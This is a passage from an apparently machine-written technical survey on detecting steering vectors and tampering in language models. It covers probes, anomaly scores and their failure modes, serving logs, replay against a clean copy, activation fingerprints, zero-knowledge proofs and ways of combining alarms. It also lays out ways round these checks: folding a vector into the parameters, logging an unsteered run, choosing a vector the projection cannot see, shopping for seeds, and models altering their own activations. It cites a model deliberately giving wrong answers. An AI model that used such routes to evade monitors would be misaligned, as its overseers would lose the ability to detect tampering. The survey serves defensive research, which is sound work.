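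Measured test awareness is just as ambiguous, because it rose both when a prompt looked like a test and when the researchers added a vector.

Steered and prompted activations may differ, since Mishra and colleagues proved that a prompt almost never reproduces a steered state exactly. But none of these readers is trained to report that difference. Oracles are trained to answer questions about ordinary text, and autoencoders to rebuild ordinary activations. The reader that writes examples looks for a text that produces nearly the same direction, so it is in effect searching for a prompt that could explain the activation. With 64 attempts, its best texts matched ordinary activations with an average cosine of 0.87, after subtracting the average activation. A much lower cosine could be a sign of steering, but it could also mean that the original text was unusual.

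A reader of provenance would need examples in which the content and the source vary independently. For each concept, the training data should include at least these cases:

| The prompt contains the concept | Someone adds its vector | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The concept is absent |
| Yes | No | It came from the prompt |
| No | Yes | It came from the vector |
| Yes | Yes | Both contributed |

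With only the first and third cases, the reader could learn only to detect the concept. Fonseca Rivera's training data for self-reports is close to this design, but its examples without steering were clean runs and random noise. The vectors should also vary in strength and, where possible, make the model's answers as likely as the prompt does. Otherwise the reader may learn to attribute strong beliefs to vectors.

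The other two routes need pairs of models, one that learned a fact in pretraining and one that acquired it through fine-tuning or a knowledge edit. A reader trained on these pairs could learn to recognise the particular altered model instead of the kind of change. Bersia and Gaintseva warn of this problem with their own probes, which they trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned models. A fair test would therefore hold out whole models, concepts and methods of making vectors from training. It would also include unusual but harmless cases, such as rare languages and lower-precision parameters.

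When several sources are present, researchers need to check which ones affected the answer before labeling the example, because an added vector may have had no effect. They can use the method from the hint experiments, removing one source and running the model again several times to see whether the answer changes. This works for vectors the researchers added themselves, but a monitor can't use it on a vector it doesn't know about.

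The reader's input would also have to change. Oracles and autoencoders both discard the length of an activation, which steering can alter, and the standard autoencoder takes input from only one layer. A reader that received unscaled activations from several layers could compare the state before and after the layer where the steering vector was added. The reader would have to outperform a model given only the transcript to show that it was using the activations, because a transcript-only model can't distinguish two runs with identical text.

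## Why one internal score is not enough

Most of the methods described so far produce a number, such as a probe's probability, a distance from ordinary traffic or an oracle's confidence. Each method has its own weaknesses, but some problems affect any single score.

### Many causes for the same number

A score reduces the thousands of numbers in an activation to one, so many different activations get the same score and no threshold can separate them. This problem is worse for some scores than others. In an extreme case, the Mahalanobis score of Feng and colleagues flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili. When they used perplexity instead, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, the combined monitor flagged 10.9% of the same conversations, while their safety classifier alone flagged none.

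Ordinary typing errors also move activations a long way. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and compared the activations at the affected token. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the activation rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect faded within about ten tokens, but many probes read only the end of the user's message, so an error there can still affect them. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing a final question mark to a slash rotated the activation there by 26 degrees, while two unrelated prompts typically differ by 35 degrees. With about three small errors per message, a probe for malicious prompts caught 85.4% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, down from 97.4%.

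A prompt's format also affects detection. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors that read text instead of activations, and reports that structural changes, such as wrapping a prompt in JSON, mainly increase false alarms on harmless prompts.

A score that seems to detect anomalies sometimes mostly measures text length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested several scores by their AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous text scores above a random normal one. One score, based on how activations spread out and drift across layers, reached 0.919 on spam messages but fell to 0.530, close to chance, when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. A second score rose from 0.828 to 0.848 under the same control, which reversed the ranking of the two.

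Saghir also found distance scores that ranked texts backwards. On hate speech, a classifier trained on nine features of the activations reached 0.644, but the distance computed from the same features reached only 0.444. The mean squared distance of a group from the reference centre has two parts:

mean of D² = (distance of the group's own centre)² + (spread around that centre).

The hateful messages were centred farther from the reference than ordinary messages were, but they were so tightly clustered that many of them lay closer to it. Steering might have a similar effect in later layers if, for example, it drew every response towards one topic. An alarm triggered by large distances would then miss the steering.

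A monitor can also become unreliable when the model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, and an update that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

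Even if a score responded only to one particular direction, it might not reveal how that direction got into the activations. In a widely read experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by editing its parameters directly, without training. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. The algebra is simple for an edit that adds a matrix vuᵀ to a feed-forward matrix W. For any input x,

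(W + vuᵀ)x = Wx + (u·x)v.

The last term is a steering vector v with strength u·x. An operator who detected v in the activations would have to inspect the parameters to tell whether someone had edited the model or was steering it.

### When steering is rare

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of steered requests and flags 1% of ordinary ones, and that 1 request in 10,000 involves steering. In a million requests:

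| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The share of alarms that are real is

95/(95 + 9,999) = 0.94%.

The monitor classifies about 99% of requests correctly, but more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Anthropic's hidden safeguard affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Even if all of that traffic had involved steering, under 3% of this monitor's alarms would have been real. If an update raised the false-positive rate to 15.12%, as in Shire and Kim's worst case, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real at the original rate of steering.

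For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of the original. With a matched filter on Gaussian activations, that requires a separation of 5.4 standard deviations instead of 4.0, which a somewhat stronger vector could achieve. Verifying that rate is harder, because an operator would need about 32,000 ordinary requests without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it. Many of the experiments described so far used a few hundred clean examples or fewer.

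Repeating the same measurement doesn't help much, because it repeats the same errors. A conversation in Swahili that wrongly gets a high score once will get it again. The operator needs a second kind of evidence that doesn't fail on the same requests.

If someone steers every request, the operator can average the score over thousands of requests and compare the result with an earlier period. This comparison would reveal a shift far too small to detect in one conversation, but a change in what customers ask about could also move the average.

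### Reading the text instead of the computation

In an unsteered run, the tokens and parameters determine the activations, so a probe may detect nothing that a simpler tool couldn't find in the text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. On short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35 (0 is chance, and negative values mean a backwards ranking), while a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73. The cues were also specific to the kind of text. Probes trained on newspaper articles ranked the chats backwards in the Gemma and Qwen models tested, with a median d′ of about −0.5.

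*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured what a monitor gains from the model's original run. Four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters received anecdotes from people asking whether they had been in the wrong, along with a hint about which answer the user preferred. Each model answered with a single token and no written reasoning. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

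The monitor was a small set of extra parameters that became active only after the model had answered. It could therefore read everything in the KV cache without influencing the answer. The researchers trained separate monitors on the original runs and on three altered versions of the same conversations. All of them had to predict what the hint had done in the original run. A simple baseline used only how strongly the model had preferred the hinted answer to the alternative:

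| AUROC | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text packed into one user message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Preference for the hinted answer only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations gave the best result every time, but they beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. They also gave the best result in a second task, where the hint was an instruction hidden in a proposed code change.

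The comparison shows that most of what the monitor needed could be recomputed from nearly the same words, though it doesn't strictly test text alone, since the same model processed every altered conversation. The original activations helped more in the hardest cases, where paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint had mattered. All the predictors did worse on these cases, and the simple baseline's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the others. The monitor trained on original runs did best in all four models, often by a wider margin than before.

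Steering is different because an added vector leaves no trace in the prompt. Oldfield and colleagues also added or subtracted a fixed random vector at the answer token in Qwen3-14B, and the same kind of monitor learned to tell whether the vector had been added or subtracted. Monitors can therefore use information that exists only in the activations, but they have to be trained on a task that requires it. A monitor trained to predict behaviour that the text already explains can score 0.97 and still be useless for detecting steering.

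Models can also partly alter their own activations when instructed to, as Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026). This weakens monitors that rely on activations.

### Directions without fixed meanings

A matched filter can detect a known vector regardless of how the vector affects the model. But an operator who interprets the score as evidence about the model's behaviour usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, moving further along a direction should make its concept more intense, and adding two directions should combine their concepts.

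Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both predictions. Hewitt trained a single steering vector v together with four strengths, so that each strength steers the model towards a different task and not the other three. One task is to write responses with a negative tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards their own task, but their sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task.

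As the strength of the first vector increases, the score v·h keeps rising but the model switches from one behaviour to another, so a score twice as high wouldn't mean twice as much of the same behaviour. With the second pair, a monitor could correctly detect both vectors and the operator would still predict the wrong behaviour.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial, because Hewitt optimised them to behave this way. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better than differences of means. The experiments don't show how common such vectors are, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. These vectors matter most to an operator who suspects someone chose one to mislead the monitor.

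Vectors pointing in different directions can also change a model's behaviour in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports many such vectors for five traits in two models. A list of known vectors therefore can't cover every way of producing a behaviour.

Even when a model represents some information clearly, further training can change how the model uses it. Laubrock compared six base models with versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants. Probes could separate human from AI texts in all of them, but the models' own answers mostly didn't reflect this. The further training lowered the answers' d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two kinds of text, by an average of 0.34. In Gemma 3 12B, d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on textbook summaries.

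Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until they were post-trained. A truth probe would have given nearly the same reading before and after post-training, even though those models' answers changed a lot. The effect on authorship varied in size with the model, the texts and the wording of the prompt, so an operator couldn't correct for it with a single adjustment.

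There is also evidence of stable structure inside a single model, from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). The outputs of neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward blocks, kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. So some internal signals can be interpreted despite Hewitt's results, but an operator still has to test what a given signal means in a given model.

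### Labels that nobody can check

Labels for steering are easy to get, because experimenters know when they added a vector. It is much harder to label whether the vector changed what the model believes or only what it says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same problem for lies, where the correct label depends on what the model believed when it made the statement.

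Smith and colleagues' clearest example is a system prompt telling Google's Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim after this prompt, but not after one telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen. The first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief. If so, the statement "I am Qwen" was honest, though a tester might label it a lie.

The model treats other scenarios as fiction. In one, a secret service agent has to assure the president that some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response described the agent's posture and expression, as a novel would. The score from a probe trained on such examples might measure role-play instead of deception.

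In a third example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question and said the correct answer would help with a weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation that the error was deliberate. A tester who looked only at the chosen letter would record an attempt to deceive the user, but the explanation makes deception unlikely.

Researchers can label a model's responses as honest or deceptive using its written reasoning, which sometimes reveals its intentions. Smith and colleagues consider this useful for current models, but the method labels deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. A detector could then score well by recognising words about deceiving people, and nobody would know whether it worked when those words were absent.

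More examples wouldn't fix wrong labels. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a useful probe may need very few positive examples if there are plenty of negative ones. That result comes mainly from easily labelled cases such as spam and, according to the paper, may not extend to complex misbehaviour.

### Where a single score works well

A single score can be very effective when the model is fixed, the vector is known and traffic is stable. The operator can calibrate the threshold on the same kind of requests that the monitor will receive. They only need to detect whether the vector is present, without interpreting it or deciding what the model believes.

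A single score also takes very little compute. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, while scoring one activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000.

Simple probes do well on data similar to their training data. A linear probe on one activation per message achieved the 97.4% detection rate that David and colleagues measured before adding typing errors. But on data sets left out of training, the AUROC of their probes fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typing errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes have difficulty with shifts to very long contexts and conversations with many turns. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that probes can degrade when the data changes, even if the model doesn't.

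A probe can remain useful after some changes to the prompt. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses a probe to detect when a model mixes up which facts in its prompt belong together. Without retraining, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interfering information changed. With two changes at once, it did better in five of the six.

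Operators can also repair several of the faults with little effort. Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate after updates by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold again, which needed no new labels. David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the user's message in a copy of the KV cache and read the activation there, a few tokens away from the errors. This reduced the loss in detection from 12 percentage points to 0.6.

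The rarity of steering is also less of a problem if an alarm only triggers a closer check. The monitor in that example flags about 10,000 of a million requests, including 95 of the 100 steered ones. An operator who could never examine a million requests in detail might manage 10,000.

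## Serving records and recomputation

When an alarm flags a request, the operator can examine the request's activations. If the server recorded what went into the run, the operator can also run the same tokens through a trusted copy of the model and compare the results.

The text of the answers can't replace such records, as Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves in a few lines. Let P(w) be the model's probability for the next token w, and let Q(w) be any other distribution over tokens that the model could produce. If the server adds

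s(w) = log [Q(w)/P(w)]

to each token's score before the softmax, the customer receives tokens drawn exactly from Q. A different model whose own distribution is Q would produce the same text without any intervention.

### What a server can record

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | Did the context contain the answer, or evidence for it? |
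| Hash of the parameters | Did the server use the official parameters? |
| Steering settings: vector, strength, layers, tokens | Did the operator's own software add a vector? |
| Random seed and sampling settings | Do the chosen tokens follow from the model's probabilities? |
| Sampled activations | Did anyone add a vector that the settings don't mention? |
| Dated hashes of earlier versions | When did the parameters last change? |

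A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, but so does a harmless conversion to lower precision. The operator therefore needs a hash for every approved version.

None of these records directly identifies pretraining as the source of an answer. The operator has to infer it when the context doesn't contain the answer, nobody steered the model, and the original pretrained copy answers the same way. The prompt record shows only that the answer was available. To check whether the model used it, the operator can delete the passage containing the answer and run the model again.

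Most of these records are practical to keep. With *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for vLLM, engineers set the steering method, strength, layers and vector in a configuration file. Individual requests can override the file, so the log has to contain the values each request used. The plug-in can also save activations from chosen layers, in full or reduced to an average or a length. *IMMACULATE* proposes logging the model's scores each time it chooses a token, and estimates that this takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. The provider can delete the data after a set period if nobody asks for an audit.

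### Subtracting a clean run

Suppose someone adds αv to the output of layer 20, and the server logs the tokens and the activations at that layer. The operator then feeds the logged tokens, including the ones the model generated, to a clean copy of the model.

1. Both runs start from the same tokens, so the first layer receives the same input.
2. Every layer up to the 20th computes its output from the layer below, at the current and earlier positions. The vector enters only after layer 20 has finished, so none of these inputs contains it, even if someone also steered the earlier tokens.
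3. Both runs therefore compute the same h at layer 20, and the steered run then adds αv.

Subtracting one from the other gives

recorded activation − recomputed activation = αv + ε,

where ε is numerical noise. The ordinary variation between texts, which makes an unknown vector so hard to detect in a single activation, cancels completely. The operator doesn't need to know v in advance, because the difference reveals it. It also doesn't matter if steering changed every word of the answer, since the clean copy reads the recorded words instead of choosing its own.

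The noise arises because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the server's load. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times and always choosing its most likely token, produced 80 different outputs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU matched the first run token for token. Replay keeps the tokens fixed, so small rounding differences can't grow into different texts.

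The common 16-bit format bf16 rounds a number by up to about 0.4%. Anthropic's test-awareness vectors were about 1% as long as a typical activation, so a single rounding step couldn't produce a difference of that size. Rounding errors build up over many layers, but averaging the difference over 100 tokens would reduce independent errors by a factor of ten and leave a constant vector unchanged.

Above layer 20, the later layers transform the difference, and it no longer equals αv. If someone steers several layers, the operator can isolate each vector by recomputing one layer at a time from its recorded input:

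recorded output of layer ℓ − recomputed output of layer ℓ = αv(ℓ) + ε.

Recomputing a layer for one token also requires the activations entering that layer for all earlier tokens, because attention uses them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a coarser version in which the provider records the activations entering and leaving each block of layers, and their hashes, and the client recomputes a chosen block inside secure hardware. The method is meant to detect substituted models and fabricated outputs, but a vector added inside the block should also cause a mismatch.

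The place where the difference begins is a clue to its cause:

| Cause | Lowest layer with a difference | Difference across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added at layer ℓ | ℓ | Same direction at each steered token |
| Changed parameters | Lowest changed layer | Usually varies with the text |
| Instructions missing from the recorded prompt | First layer | Varies with the text |
| Different hardware or software | First layer | Small, with no consistent direction |
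| Token scores changed after the last layer | None | None |

These patterns follow from the way a transformer computes, but the verification studies discussed below did not test them with steering vectors.

### Folded vectors and false records

Anyone who can edit the parameters can make a steering vector permanent. If a layer's last step computes Wx + b, then

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv),

so changing the constant b has exactly the same effect as adding αv at every token. If the operator's "trusted" copy contains the same change, replay finds no difference. A copy with the official parameters would reveal αv, but only a hash of the server's parameters would show whether someone had edited them or steered the model.

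Replay also depends on whoever runs the server logging activations honestly. A dishonest operator could record each activation just before adding the steering vector, or could generate the answer with steering, run the finished text through the unsteered model, and log those activations instead. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as a limit of all activation fingerprints, which show that the model produces these activations when it reads the text, but not that it wrote the text. An operator checking its own servers for errors or for tampering by an employee can reduce this risk by keeping the logging under separate control. A customer has to trust the provider's log or find another way to check.

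### Smaller records of activations

Storing a full activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 KB per token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to about 8 bytes. Once every 32 tokens, the server encodes the 128 largest values in the last layer's activation, along with their positions, as a polynomial. A verifier with the model's parameters and the full text runs all the tokens through the model in one pass, finds its own 128 largest values, and compares them with the record. Large values work well for this because rounding affects them least.

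The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in position or in their power of two, or if the remaining digits differ too much. In tests on several GPUs and versions of the attention software, honest runs produced at most 28 such mismatches. Substituting another model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to praise tacos, produced at least 67. The method also detected servers that used bf16 while claiming a more precise format. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, creating the record added 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

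Ong and colleagues did not test steering. Their thresholds allow the remaining digits to differ by an average of 10 units in the last binary place, which is 4 to 8% of a value, so steering that changed the largest final-layer values by less than this could go undetected. They acknowledge that small prompt changes and slight fine-tuning are also harder to detect.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test to steering in *TensorCommitments*, injecting random noise into a model's parameters or activations. They report that TOPLOC can miss noise in early layers when the final activations hardly change. In their method, the provider commits to the activations of every block before learning which layers the verifier will check, and the verifier then recomputes selected values. This method detected 96% of attacks on a Llama model, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, and added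 about 1% to the time to generate a response. These rates may not apply to steering, because random noise has no consistent direction or purpose. The results do suggest that an operator should sample activations throughout the model, not only at the end.

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses an activation a into a much shorter list of numbers, f = Pa, where P is a random projection that the server and verifier generate from a shared seed. The verifier computes its own list and measures the distance between the two. The researchers tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. From two tokens, it detected parameters stored at 4 bits instead of 16 with an AUROC above 0.999, counting only false-positive rates below 1%. An 8-bit KV cache was harder to detect and took up to 20 tokens in the largest model. When the server and verifier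 used the same type of GPU, less than one byte per token was enough to detect it.

This experiment did not include steering either, but the projection is well suited to it. If the server records the activation where someone adds αv, the two lists differ by

αPv + Pε.

The operator can average this difference over tokens and compare it with Pv for each known vector v. But an attacker who knows P could choose a vector v for which Pv is zero.

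### Checking tokens against the seed

The other method, Token-DiFR, needs no activations from the server. Many serving engines choose a token by drawing a random number g(i) for each token i and taking the token with the largest score(i) + T·g(i), where T is the temperature, a setting for how random the output is. A verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers. If t is the token the server sent and t̂ is the one the verifier would have chosen, the disagreement is

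δ = [score(t̂) + T·g(t̂)] − [score(t) + T·g(t)].

δ is zero when the two tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time in honest runs. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs on approved hardware. The server's only extra work is using a known seed. The verifier needs one pass through the model, which usually takes less time than generating the text.

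With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit parameters with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The researchers also tested Token-DiFR on a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a bug that chose randomly among the top tokens 1% of the time. When they allowed several types of hardware for the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard score could not reliably detect the temperature change or the mildest version of the bug.

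The Token-DiFR experiments did not include steering. In principle, the method can detect two cases that activation records miss: a server that changes the token scores after the last layer, and one that generates an answer with steering but logs an unsteered run. Steering that changes no tokens leaves δ at about zero, but it also has no effect on that answer. The customer or an auditor should choose the seed, because a provider could otherwise try many seeds until the unsteered model gave the answer the provider wanted.

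### Proofs for customers of closed models

Both DiFR methods require the parameters, which customers of a closed model don't have. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a customer verify a computation without seeing the parameters, hidden prompt or activations:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the parameters, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It can't change any of these later without publishing a new commitment.
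2. While the model runs, the server records the inputs and outputs of its operations.
3. The provider commits to this record, and a random challenge then selects some operations and generated tokens.
4. The provider proves that each selected operation follows from its recorded inputs and the committed parameters, within a limit for rounding error, and that each selected token follows the sampling rule.
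5. The customer checks the proof against the request and the response on an ordinary processor.

For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, a response that took 5.5 seconds to generate took about 570 seconds to prove, around 103 times as long, and 11 seconds to check. Song suggests proving a random 1% of responses. Proofs take even longer for larger models. In *Seal, Then Sample*, a sampled proof for a 70-billion-parameter model took about 13.9 hours, mostly to run the model in the integer arithmetic that the proof requires.

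In Song's main test, the verifier accepted an honest response and rejected all 13 invalid cases. These included altered parameters, 4-bit parameters, skipped layers, a shortened context and a changed hidden prompt. None involved a steering vector. Song concentrates on ways a provider could save money, which steering doesn't do.

The formal guarantee is also too weak for detecting steering. With the default settings, it applies only if at least half of the generated tokens, or half of the computation in one of its categories, break the rules. Suppose a provider generates an answer with steering, then runs the model on that text without steering and records only the second run. If 2% of the tokens violate the sampling rule, a proof that checks 51 random tokens, as in Song's lighter setting, has a 36% chance (0.98⁵¹) of missing every violation. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output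 tokens from what the system protects against.

### Changes between versions

Records of single requests show which parameters the server used, but not how those parameters came about. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, designs an audit record for models that keep learning after release. It contains a timestamp, a hash of the model's state, and a measure of how much its behaviour has changed. For a fixed set of test inputs x, the change from version t−1 to version t is

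δ(t) = sum over x and y of p(t−1)(y|x) · log [p(t−1)(y|x)/p(t)(y|x)],

where p(t)(y|x) is the probability that version t gives output y. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero if the two versions behave identically on the test inputs. Nagaraj prefers it to the distance between the parameters because a large change to the parameters can have little effect on behaviour, and a small one can have a large effect.

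Each hash also covers the previous hash and the latest training data:

H(t) = hash(parameters(t), H(t−1), hash(data(t))).

Changing an old record would change every later hash, so an auditor who holds the latest hash can detect the change. To save space, the system adds a record only when the accumulated change in behaviour since the last record exceeds a threshold.

Nagaraj proves that some parameter changes are too small for such monitoring to detect, however sensitive it is, and recommends periodic direct audits as well. The choice of test inputs also matters, because a planted fact about golf might hardly affect the results on a test set with no questions about golf.

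If the operator keeps the old model versions as well as their hashes, it can find out when a belief appeared by asking them the same question. For a belief that appeared once and stayed, a binary search through 1,000 versions takes about ten tests. If the original pretrained model already has the belief, no later change is needed to explain it.

Activations offer another way to compare versions. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, runs the same prompts through two models and measures the distance between the activations for every pair of prompts within each model. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, then

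drift = 1 − ρ.

Across 23 pairs of base models and their instruction-trained versions, Raju's measure showed an average drift of 25.1%, while CKA, a standard measure of similarity between representations, showed a change of 12.9%. The two measures use different scales, so these figures alone don't show which is the better alarm. When Raju added increasing noise to the activations of 26 text-embedding models, Raju's measure crossed a 5% threshold before CKA in 19 of them and never after it. In a separate test of small parameter changes that barely affected accuracy, both measures raised false alarms in about 7% of cases, compared with around 40% for Procrustes distance.

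Raju did not test planted facts, and instruction training changes a model far more than planting one fact does. The measure is also poorly suited to detecting steering, because adding the same small vector to every activation should hardly change which prompts are closest together. The measure also needs many prompts, while the anomaly scores can be computed for a single request.

### Faithful computation of a false belief

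All of these single-request checks test whether an output follows from particular tokens and parameters. If someone trained a model on synthetic documents claiming that Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf, and the provider hashed the parameters afterwards, the hash would match, replay would show only rounding noise, and a zero-knowledge proof that the model produced the false answer would be valid. The checks would also pass if the falsehood came from a retrieved document that the server recorded correctly. A provider could fold a steering vector into the parameters before committing to them, and truthfully prove that it used those parameters for every customer.

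Extending the records to training would help trace planted facts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* applies its block-by-block checks to both fine-tuning and serving, so a client can verify that the provider carried out the training correctly. An auditor could then connect the parameters to a particular data set, but would still have to judge whether the data was true.

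## Combining internal signals with other evidence

A single score is weak evidence when steering is rare, because most of its alarms are false. A second signal can fix this only if it doesn't raise false alarms on the same requests.

### What a second alarm is worth

An alarm's likelihood ratio is the share of steered requests that set it off, divided by the share of ordinary requests that do. For an alarm that catches 95% of steered requests and flags 1% of ordinary ones, the ratio is 95. Multiplying the odds of steering by this ratio gives the odds after the alarm. For two alarms A and B,

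odds after = odds before × [p(A|steered)/p(A|ordinary)] × [p(B|A, steered)/p(B|A, ordinary)].

The last factor depends on how often B goes off when A already has.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 involves steering and both alarms have the error rates above. If their errors are independent, each factor is 95, the odds rise to about 0.9 to 1, and the probability of steering is 47%. But an unusual topic may set off both alarms. If B follows half of A's false alarms, the last factor falls from 95 to 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the probability is only about 2%. In a million requests:

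| | Steered requests that set off both | Ordinary requests that set off both | Share of double alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Half of A's false alarms also set off B | 90 | 5,000 | 2% |

In both rows, B flags 1% of ordinary requests overall. An operator who measured each alarm separately couldn't tell the two situations apart, and would have to count how often ordinary requests set off both alarms.

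The operator should choose signals that fail for different reasons. Two anomaly scores from neighbouring layers will probably both flag an unsteered conversation in Swahili. A log of steering settings won't, because the conversation's language doesn't affect it, but the log doesn't record steering applied outside the official software.

### Combining scores before setting a threshold

An alarm records only whether a score crossed a threshold, so adding the scores first keeps more information. Suppose two scores follow bell curves, each separates steered from ordinary requests by d standard deviations, and their correlation is ρ. Their sum then has a separation of

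d√(2/(1 + ρ)).

The 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate above correspond to a separation of d = 4 for each score. Combining two independent scores raises the separation to 5.7. If the operator still catches 95% of steered requests, about three quarters of the alarms will be real, compared with 47% when each score has its own alarm and both must go off. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the combined separation is 4.6 and only about 6% of the alarms are real.

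Engineers can also use stacking, in which a small classifier takes the scores as inputs and learns a coefficient for each from labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) combined a linear probe on Claude's activations with a separate language model that reads the conversation. Both were meant to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, a weighted average of the two scores missed fewer attacks than either monitor alone. Averaging the scores of two text classifiers gave a much smaller improvement.

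The correlations fit this result, since the probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weighting for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations, but a plain average was close to the best weighting for the probe and the text classifier.

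A monitor can also combine measurements from several layers. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor at each layer, extracted the directions it relied on, and measured how far an activation lay along each. A final predictor used the measurements from all the layers. They tested this on four datasets about hallucinations (false claims that a model makes up). On Llama-3.1-8B, the best combined version scored higher than the best single layer on three datasets (93.8% vs. 92.8%, 84.6% vs. 82.0% and 68.4% vs. 65.0%) and lower on the fourth (66.7% vs. 70.2%). The last two differences are within the margins of error.

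Cunningham and colleagues found a clearer benefit from combining layers. Their probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when it used every layer, and more whenever it used fewer. For detecting steering, combining layers should help most when the operator doesn't know where someone might add a vector. It can't do much about false alarms from unusual text, because every layer processes the same text.

Without labelled examples of steering, the operator can compute a Mahalanobis distance from a handful of scores, as the anomaly detectors do from thousands of activation values. This catches unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, two scores might have a correlation of 0.9 because the topic of a conversation affects both. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the squared distance is 2.4, well below the 1% threshold of 9.2, because the second high score adds little evidence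 when the two usually rise together. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the squared distance is 45, because scores this correlated rarely differ so much.

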